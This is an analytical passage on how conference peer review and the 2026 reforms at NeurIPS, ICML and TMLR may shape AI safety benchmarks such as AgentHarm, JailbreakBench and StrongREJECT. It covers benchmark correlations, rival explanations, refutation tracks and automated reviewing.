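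Correlations between benchmarks can depend on how many models are tested. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and R-Judge with seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but a correlation of 0.02 with 18. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had correlations of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. A reviewer who asks for 20 models rather than three may therefore be right that the benchmark needs them, at least if the paper is meant to show that it measures more than capability.

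Reviewers could also ask authors to report the correlation itself, as Ren and colleagues recommend. NeurIPS published their paper in its Datasets and Benchmarks track, so the track's reviewers were at least open to the argument.

### Incentives to publish

Neither of the large reviews measured the effect of publication incentives. Yu and colleagues say that current benchmarks mostly use preset prompts "optimized for ease of measurement", and that easily understood metrics can satisfy researchers, companies and the media at once. They did not code anything about peer review. Bean and colleagues treat publication at a leading conference as a sign of basic quality, and acknowledge that their sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without formal review.

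*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses incentives more directly. It reviews about 110 studies from 2014 to 2024 and cites complaints that publication in AI depends on numbers "and little else", that researchers gain more from publishing new models than from careful evaluation, and that work on data has low status. It also cites an argument that peer review favours benchmarks that interest machine-learning researchers over those suited to a particular practical use.

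The papers that Eriksson and colleagues collected show that many researchers believe publication incentives distort benchmarks, but they don't show how large the distortion is. The team deliberately looked for papers that criticise benchmarks, and found them by following citations from one influential critique, so a study that found no problem was unlikely to be included.

Many of the complaints also concern researchers who publish models. If reviewers expect a new model to score highly on a famous benchmark, its developers will keep using that benchmark even when a specialised one would suit the model better. This helps explain why old benchmarks stay in use, but it explains less about why new ones use pass rates or leave out severity.

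However, the review by Eriksson and colleagues cites a 2024 survey that found most influential benchmarks had come out as preprints without rigorous peer review. If so, conference reviewers can't have revised or selected those benchmarks before they became influential. Their developers might still have designed them with a conference in mind.

### Rival explanations

Several causes other than peer review could produce the same kind of benchmark. Each should leave a different pattern:

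| Explanation | Pattern if it is the main cause | Pattern if review is the main cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | Richer teams use more expert labelling wherever they publish | Teams with equal budgets differ according to whether they submit to conferences |
| Easy automation | Graded scores spread everywhere once software can assign them cheaply | Pass rates persist in conference papers but decline elsewhere |
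| Needs of developers and regulators | Benchmarks change when company policies or laws change | Benchmarks change when reviewing rules change |
| Skills of the field | Teams with outside specialists build different benchmarks for the same conference | Teams of all backgrounds build similar benchmarks for the same conference |
| Copying | Benchmarks resemble the ones they borrow from, wherever they appear | Benchmarks at one conference resemble each other even if they share no material |
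| Limited knowledge of risks | Known risks dominate everywhere, including in companies' private tests | Known risks dominate mainly in conference papers |

Human ratings and long interactions take time and money, which is a good explanation for their scarcity. But this can't explain why so few papers report confidence intervals or list the risks they leave out, because a paragraph on blind spots takes almost no time or money to write.

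Ease of automation is a better explanation for the lack of human scoring than for the reliance on pass-or-fail scoring, since graded scores such as StrongREJECT's are just as easy to automate.

The choice of automatic scoring method also affects what a benchmark measures. Desai and colleagues tested whether pairs of benchmarks ranked models more similarly when they shared a subject or when they shared a format, such as multiple choice or free answers scored by a language model. Format predicted similarity more strongly, with a coefficient of 0.28 against 0.14 for subject. When they split benchmarks into just two formats, those scored by a language model and all others, shared format had a coefficient of 0.53 and shared subject no longer predicted greater similarity. Researchers who choose a judge for convenience may therefore change which models look safe. The study excluded benchmarks that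 need human scoring, so it can't show whether people would have ranked the models differently.

The needs of developers and regulators seem to influence what benchmarks cover more than how they are scored. AIR 2024 took its categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, and matched its results to the EU's AI Act. Yet its scoring was much like that of other benchmarks. It tested models in single exchanges and reported refusal rates without confidence intervals. When Yu and colleagues checked the benchmark against their own list of 37 recommended practices, it fully met seven.

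The effect of researchers' skills is harder to separate from the effect of review, because the people who build benchmarks also review them. A machine-learning researcher who finds a table of pass rates natural as an author will probably find it natural as a reviewer. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 study of medical AI that compared benchmarks with what clinicians said they needed. Most of the benchmarks didn't meet those needs, and there were none for the tasks clinicians most urgently wanted covered. Either the researchers' training or the reviewers' taste could be responsible. One test would be whether benchmarks from teams that include clinicians become more conventional between submission and publication.

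Copying is common. Bean and colleagues report that about 43% of the benchmarks took some of their material from existing ones, and about 8% took all of it. Elsewhere they give 38% for reuse of benchmarks or human exams, so the exact share is uncertain. But copying can also pass on the effects of earlier reviews. If a team in 2023 chose a pass rate to satisfy reviewers, a team that borrows its code in 2026 inherits that choice without thinking about reviewers. Tracing which benchmarks borrowed from which would show where a feature began, and the reviews of the first paper might show why.

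The last explanation is that researchers can test only for risks they know about. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematical model in which an evaluator and a developer each know some of the tasks that matter to society. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to do well on anything else. If the evaluator draws tasks at random and in secret, a developer unsure what will be tested prepares more broadly, perhaps even for tasks the evaluator hasn't thought of. Over repeated rounds the developer learns what the evaluator tends to test, so the benefit shrinks unless the evaluator keeps finding new tasks.

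This model is theoretical and is not evidence about real safety benchmarks. But it includes no reviewers, and its tests still miss important tasks while its developers concentrate on the tested ones. One would therefore expect benchmarks to cover mostly known risks even without conferences.

### Accepted and rejected papers

Nobody seems to have compared the safety benchmarks ICLR accepted with those it rejected. That comparison would be the most direct test of selection that public records allow, and the categories Yu and colleagues used would suit it.

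The test would need a fairly large sample. Suppose 80% of accepted benchmarks and 60% of rejected ones relied on pass rates. With 100 papers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference would run from about 8 to 32 points. With 30 in each group, it would run from about −3 to 43, so the researcher couldn't rule out that there was no difference. One year of safety benchmarks might not supply enough papers, and combining years would mix papers that faced different rules and competition.

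Even a clear difference between accepted and rejected benchmarks could reflect the quality of the papers rather than their use of pass rates. If the two groups were similar, that would be evidence against selection by reviewers but not against anticipation, because all the teams might have designed their benchmarks for the same reviewers.

### Benchmarks from outside the conferences

The other useful comparison is with benchmarks that institutes, companies or industry groups built for their own purposes. Bean and colleagues can't provide it because they included only conference papers. Yu and colleagues included preprints and at least one industry benchmark. They say the weaknesses appeared across publication venues, but they don't break the results down by venue. Since they published their coding of each benchmark, someone could add where each was published and count the weaknesses by venue.

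Benchmarks that organisations built for their own use are a better comparison group than preprints, because many preprint authors have submitted their paper to a conference or plan to. Yu and colleagues' table includes one such benchmark, AILuminate from MLCommons. They classify it as a test of known risks, cite it as an example of harmful-or-harmless scoring, and record no severity levels for it. In these respects it looks like a typical conference benchmark, although its creators had other reasons to build it.

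AILuminate's creators keep more of the benchmark secret, which helps explain its high longevity score from McGregor and colleagues. As an industry group, they don't have to follow the NeurIPS rules on releasing data.

If other industry benchmarks followed the same pattern, conference rules would be a plausible cause of openness, while pass rates and the focus on known risks would need another explanation. One benchmark is far too few to establish this. Its creators also come partly from the same research community and know the same earlier benchmarks, so the resemblance could come from copying or shared training. A proper comparison would need perhaps several dozen benchmarks from outside the conferences, matched with conference papers on the same risks by teams with similar budgets.

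## Changes to review rules and other places to publish

In 2026 NeurIPS renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks Track to the Evaluations and Datasets Track and changed its requirements for authors. Other reforms and proposals are meant to publish more criticism, discourage near-duplicate papers, or move some research out of conferences. Most are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, including those on safety benchmarks.

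### From benchmarks to evaluations

NeurIPS explained that scientific conclusions often depend as much on what researchers measure and the assumptions behind it as on a model's design. The track now covers any way of supporting a claim about an AI system, including benchmarks, user studies and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail).

| Change in 2026 | Problem it could reduce |
| --- | --- |
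| Audits of existing benchmarks, studies of saturation and refinements of old tests are explicitly in scope | Teams that repair an old benchmark risk complaints about novelty |
| Negative results are welcome | Failed replications stay unpublished |
| Authors must state which claims their evaluation supports, under what assumptions and with what limits | Readers mistake a narrow test for a general measure of safety |
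| A paper need not beat a baseline | Authors look for a better number rather than a better measure |
| Double-blind review is the default | Reviewers may be more lenient with well-known teams |

NeurIPS gave a more mundane reason for the last change, which is that the track now covers much more than datasets. Until 2025, authors could choose to let reviewers see their names. Now they can do so only if their paper centres on a dataset that they can't anonymise for scientific or ethical reasons.

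A team that repairs an older benchmark's ambiguous requests and outdated judge can now submit the repair as an audit. But NeurIPS tells reviewers to expect systematic analysis and new insights from audits, so a corrected list of requests probably wouldn't be enough. The paper would have a better chance if the corrections changed which model looked safest. Running the repaired benchmark on new models every year still isn't obviously original.

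Authors also choose a contribution type, and reviewers get different advice for each. NeurIPS asks reviewers whether a benchmark fills a meaningful gap or allows "reliable comparison across methods", so a reviewer still has a reason to ask for 20 models. The advice for human-centred evaluations is mostly about the rigour of the study and doesn't mention comparison across methods. The bank-fraud team's original design, in which three investigators read every answer from three models, might therefore do better as a human-centred evaluation. But reviewers could object that paying experts to label answers isn't really a study of how people interact with AI.

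Requiring teams to state their claims addresses a common omission, since Yu and colleagues found that only about a third of safety benchmarks specified which risks they covered or left out. The requirement may also protect narrow benchmarks from demands for more categories. But a team can comply by adding a paragraph of standard caveats without changing the benchmark.

Double-blind review will probably make less difference to benchmarks that are already in use. JailbreakBench had about ten users before its first reviews came back, and anyone who knew the benchmark could have guessed who wrote the paper.

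The reform gives authors more reason to start an audit and reviewers official grounds to accept one. The track had already published some critical work, including StrongREJECT and *Safetywashing*, so the largest effect may be on researchers who had assumed that such papers weren't worth writing. The reform has little effect on how papers are revised, because the track keeps the main conference's timetable and authors still have only days to respond to reviews.

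The reform also doesn't cover safety tests that appear in papers about something else. NeurIPS asks authors to choose a track by their main contribution and doesn't let them switch later. A team that proposes a new defence and builds a small benchmark to test it would normally submit to the main track, where reviewers treat the benchmark as evidence for the defence.

### What the first figures can show

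NeurIPS doesn't seem to have published acceptance figures for the new track yet. As a baseline, NeurIPS reported that the track received 1,995 submissions in 2025 and that 84% of the accepted papers introduced new datasets. That share should fall if the reform encourages audits and critiques.

However, it could also fall without anyone doing more critical work if authors move papers over from the main track, as NeurIPS expects. Acceptance rates for each contribution type would be more informative, and NeurIPS could calculate them from the submission forms. For example, if it accepted new benchmarks at twice the rate of audits, that would suggest reviewers still prefer new benchmarks, although the audits might also be weaker papers.

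NeurIPS also surveyed authors and reviewers in 2025. Of the 851 authors who replied, 25% said review quality needed improvement, and some of them complained that reviewers cared more about new methods than about real-world impact. Of the 155 reviewers who replied, 11% had judged papers without opening the dataset, so they were very unlikely to have noticed ambiguous requests in it. The 11% figure may be an underestimate, because only about 6% of the track's reviewers took part and the more conscientious ones were probably more likely to reply.

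The survey report also shows that few 2025 submissions included the "Responsible AI" fields while they were optional, which gives a baseline for judging whether the fields change authors' behaviour. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, by Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, made them compulsory for 2026. Even if nearly all 2026 submissions fill them in, the datasets may test the same things as before.

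### A proposed track for refutations

A flaw that reviewers miss can stay in the record for years. Journals can publish corrections or force a retraction, but the large machine-learning conferences mostly leave both to the authors. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proposed that conferences set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track for papers that challenge earlier research.

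They argue that better reviewing can't solve the problem. Reviewers are unpaid and have several weeks at most, while finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters usually takes longer. Critics can post their findings on social media or as public comments at ICLR, but few people see the comments, and no independent expert checks the findings in either place. Critics who submit their findings as an ordinary paper may get reviewers who don't care about the work being criticized, or who helped to write it.

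A critique submitted to the proposed track would have to be rigorous and constructive, address a central claim of the original paper and concern influential work. The conference would link the critique to the original and give the original authors a chance to respond. The track would also accept critiques of papers whose experiments work as described but whose conclusions mislead. Much of the criticism of attack success rates would fit, because the percentages are often reproducible and the problem is how they are compared.

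One of the three objections Schaeffer and colleagues discuss is that conferences already publish important refutations. Jailbreak research gives this some support, since NeurIPS has published prominent critiques of attack success rates. But nobody knows how many other critiques reviewers rejected or researchers never wrote up.

Another objection is that the track would attract nitpicking and personal feuds. Schaeffer and colleagues think strict standards and a right of reply would limit this. It could still be a serious problem for safety benchmarks, because a company whose model scores badly has a commercial reason to attack the test. But that company might be the only party with the money to check the benchmark properly, so excluding its critiques would be a mistake.

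Refutations can also be wrong. One group reported that a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere was not robust, then found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. Tests with adaptive attacks are especially prone to such errors because they depend heavily on the tester.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the proposal is mainly anecdotal. For example, they point out that a published critique of a well-known paper had 2% as many citations as the original. But most papers get far fewer citations than a famous one, so the comparison can't show that the venue caused the gap.

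One of their examples illustrates the purpose of the new duty to state claims. In 2020 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini criticised a privacy method called InstaHide because its creators had called it private without saying what that meant. Without a definition, nobody could show that an attack had broken it. A benchmark that claims to measure "safety" without defining it has the same weakness. If its creators say instead that it measures how often a model gives usable instructions for bank fraud, a critic can check whether it does.

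A refutations track would change selection by giving critiques a dedicated place to be published. It might also change anticipation, since authors who expect a public challenge have more reason to check their judge. A published critique would come too late to change the original paper during review, and a critic would still have to find the flaw.

### Reproducibility papers and journals

NeurIPS adopted part of this idea in 2026, when it made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) an official track. The challenge began at ICLR in 2018 as an invitation to repeat published experiments. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, researchers had little reason to do such work because it scores badly on novelty. The organisers count a careful but unsuccessful attempt to reproduce a result as a contribution.

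Authors first have to get their paper accepted by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that reviews papers all year. The MLRC committee then checks that the paper suits the track. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* says that the papers remain TMLR publications and are not included in the NeurIPS proceedings, and that authors present them only in Sydney, one of the conference's three sites in 2026.

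The call allows stress tests of benchmarks, but only for work published from 2025 onwards. Read literally, this allows a re-test of AgentHarm or SafeArena but not of JailbreakBench, HarmBench or StrongREJECT, which all date from 2024. Researchers have built on those three for longer, so an error in one of them could affect more papers. The Evaluations and Datasets Track has no such cut-off, so it would be the better place to submit an audit of these older benchmarks.

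MLRC (2026) accepted 16 papers, and their titles suggest that none re-tests a benchmark for jailbreaks or other misuse. The closest is probably WAREX, which uses existing benchmarks to study how reliable web agents are. Sixteen papers are too few to show a lack of interest in safety, especially since several came from student teams that may have preferred experiments they had the resources to repeat.

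One of the 16, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, won an Outstanding Paper Award. Three of the people who wrote the refutations proposal also wrote this paper, which appears to be the sample critique they released with the proposal in June 2025. Its success weakens their claim that critics have no reputable outlet. But the outlet is slow, since the critique's presentation at NeurIPS comes about 20 months after ICLR featured the paper it criticises.

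Teams that build new benchmarks can also publish in journals. NeurIPS (2026) announced that 88 journal papers would appear at the conference, 64 of them from TMLR. A team that publishes this way reaches the conference audience without the conference deadlines, which matters most for revision. If a TMLR reviewer asked the bank-fraud team for a new definition of harm, the team could spend two months relabelling answers, which no conference rebuttal allows.

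But journals draw on many of the same reviewers, who may have the same preferences wherever they review. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a researcher who chose TMLR because it invites reproducibility studies and still had to push back hard against indifferent reviewers. The two routes also brought only 104 papers in total to NeurIPS in 2026, compared with 7,896 in the main track.

### Thinly sliced papers at ICML

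*What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes a new rule concerning authors who submit many small variations on one theme. Each of an author's submissions now counts as prior work for the others. Related submissions must cite and discuss each other, and authors must give reviewers anonymous copies. If authors break the rule, ICML can reject all their submissions without review.

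Work on safety benchmarks is easy to split into several papers. A team could use the same code to build benchmarks for fraud, malware and harassment, then submit each as a separate paper that would seem new on its own. Under the ICML rule, reviewers of the malware paper would see the fraud paper and could ask what the malware paper adds to it.

The rule could also discourage useful specialisation. Three benchmarks with 100 requests each, labelled by different experts, may be more informative than a single benchmark with 30 requests for each kind of harm. A team that fears being accused of slicing might still combine the three, in which case the rule would have added to the pressure for breadth. The rule mainly affects anticipation, though it also has some effect on selection. It covers only papers submitted to ICML 2026, so it wouldn't obviously stop a team from sending the fraud benchmark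 to ICML and the malware benchmark to NeurIPS.

ICML also asked authors with several submissions to rank them, and flags a paper for area chairs when its rank and its review scores differ widely. This might help a slow-to-build, expert-labelled benchmark that its authors consider their best work but reviewers find too small, though only if the authors submitted other papers too.

### Whether safety researchers should use conferences at all

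Some safety researchers think conference papers are often a poor use of time. They argue that academics have stronger incentives to produce visible signs of progress, such as publications, than to make progress. By one estimate in an online debate, getting results into a machine-learning conference can halve how much research some people do, and the loss is larger if aiming for a conference changes which problem they choose. A blog post without jargon might reach as many machine-learning researchers with much less effort. Researchers who want a citable paper can post a preprint.

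Others reply that researchers who write only for forums overestimate their own work. Conference or journal reviewers would quickly see that some of it repeats older research or isn't fully thought through. Writing for outsiders also forces authors to be clearer and lets people who don't read the forums build on the results. Several participants complained that the safety community keeps rediscovering things that other fields already know.

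The estimate of a halving is one person's guess about some people and projects. The debate also mostly concerns research that is hard to explain to outsiders, such as theories of how an advanced AI might pursue goals. Benchmarks are easier to defend as conference papers because machine-learning researchers know the format and are among those who will use them. To satisfy reviewers, a theorist may have to spend weeks translating ideas into another field's vocabulary, while a benchmark team is more likely to spend that time running extra models.

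One suggestion from the debate is to post a preprint, submit it to get reviews, and decide afterwards whether to finish the process. This would work quite well for a benchmark. The bank-fraud team could use a reviewer's list of ambiguous requests and ignore the demand for 17 more models. However, a junior researcher who needs a publication to get a job can't easily withdraw, and reviewers would do unpaid work on a paper that may never appear at their conference.

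Publishing as a blog post or report removes conference selection and revision. However, a team that depends on a funder or an AI company will probably think about what that organisation wants to read, much as it might have thought about reviewers. Readers also lose the assurance that somebody outside the team has checked the judge, unless the team arranges an outside check.

The planned Alignment Journal is meant to review papers outside the conference calendar. Its founders argue that conferences lack suitable reviewers for some alignment research and tend to reject work that doesn't improve a score on a widely accepted benchmark. They also consider existing institutions too slow and hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, whereas authors at NeurIPS 2026 waited 141 days for a decision.

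The journal intends to pay reviewers and publish their names. For each accepted paper, reviewers would write a short guide to who should read it, what it contributes and what its caveats are. In a guide to a safety benchmark, reviewers could warn that the judge had been checked only on single-message attacks, so readers would know not to rely on it for longer conversations.

Most safety benchmarks probably won't qualify, however, so for now the journal changes almost nothing for a typical jailbreak benchmark. The founders want to start with conceptual and theoretical work, plus experiments that inform it, and don't plan to accept replications of empirical studies at first. The journal could change all three effects for theorists, who would write for different reviewers, revise without a fixed deadline and face different criteria.

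### Automated reviewing

All of these reforms depend on a limited supply of reviewers. Submissions to NeurIPS more than doubled between 2020 and 2025 (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). Language models could do some of the reviewing, but the conferences disagree about whether to allow it. ICLR lets reviewers use language models if they disclose it, while ICML placed each reviewer under either a strict or a permissive policy (Sokolov and Kogan, *NeurIPS 2026*, 2026).

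The Evaluations and Datasets Track bans all use of language models and AI agents in reviewing, and is not part of the main track's experiment with approved tools. NeurIPS cites the confidentiality of submissions and the lack of established good practice. Reviewers who seriously break the rule risk having their own papers rejected. The ban also addresses a complaint some authors made in the 2025 survey, that reviewers relied on AI-generated feedback.

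Read literally, the ban would stop a reviewer from running a submitted judge model to see whether it labels answers correctly. NeurIPS presumably didn't intend this, since the same guidelines explain how to run submitted code safely, but a cautious reviewer might still decide not to run the judge.

The track does use simpler automation. Software checks whether each dataset's links work and its documentation is complete, and reviewers receive the report. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, would call this integrity filtering, which means checking that a paper is what it claims to be. Integrity filtering also includes looking for fake references and confirming that the code produces the reported numbers, but a paper can pass all of these checks and still be bad science.

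Hullman objects to epistemic filtering, in which software uses detectable signals to judge how valuable the science is. These signals might include whether a result survives small changes to the analysis, or whether the researchers registered their plan in advance. Hullman found 23 recent papers that linked such signals to research quality, and argues that the evidence for the link is much weaker than many of the papers' authors assume. A false result can still replicate, for example if a model keeps beating its rivals because the test questions were in its training data.

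Authors will also adapt to any signal that affects their chances of acceptance. Suppose half of all submitted safety benchmarks are sound, and that 80% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones include a comparison of their judge with human labels. A benchmark with this comparison then has a 73% chance of being sound. Once authors learn that software looks for the comparison, the shares might rise to 95% and 85%. That chance would then fall to 53%, close to the 50% for all submissions.

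Whether this is a loss depends on what the authors add. Labeling 300 difficult answers improves the benchmark even if the authors do it only because the software requires it, and more than half of the benchmarks may end up sound. Authors who label 20 obvious refusals meet the requirement but learn nothing. Software can detect the words "human agreement" much more easily than it can tell these two cases apart.

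Baumann and colleagues, whom Hullman cites, want a moratorium on AI-generated reviews until tests show that authors can't game them and that they are as varied as human reviews. In their experiments on ICLR 2026 papers, AI reviews were less varied than human ones, and authors could exploit them by having an AI rewrite the paper. Hullman agrees about the danger but thinks the first condition can't be met, because no fixed set of signals amounts to scientific quality. Hullman instead wants developers to state what each signal is supposed to indicate, which decision it should inform, when it fails and how authors are likely to respond.

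Leaving the final decision to a human doesn't fully solve the problem. Hullman points to studies in which people rely too heavily on automated advice, particularly when they lack the time or expertise to check it. A reviewer who has six papers to review and sees an automated warning that a benchmark "tests few models" may repeat the warning without checking it.

Human reviewers already create targets of this kind, as the demand for more models suggests. With software, thousands of authors could face the same target at once and test their drafts against it before submitting. ICML planned something close to this for 2026, saying it would offer authors feedback from an advanced language model until a few days before the deadline. Such feedback could catch mistakes, such as two swapped rows in a table, but it could also lead many teams to make the same changes to their benchmarks before any reviewer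 sees them.

Automated reviewing could therefore affect all three stages, anticipation most of all. The ban in the Evaluations and Datasets Track prevents the effect on selection if reviewers obey it, but authors can still ask a language model to predict what human reviewers will want. Programme chairs from NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and two other conferences are due to discuss redesigning their venues at AI-Native Academia, a NeurIPS workshop in Atlanta on 12 and 13 December 2026.
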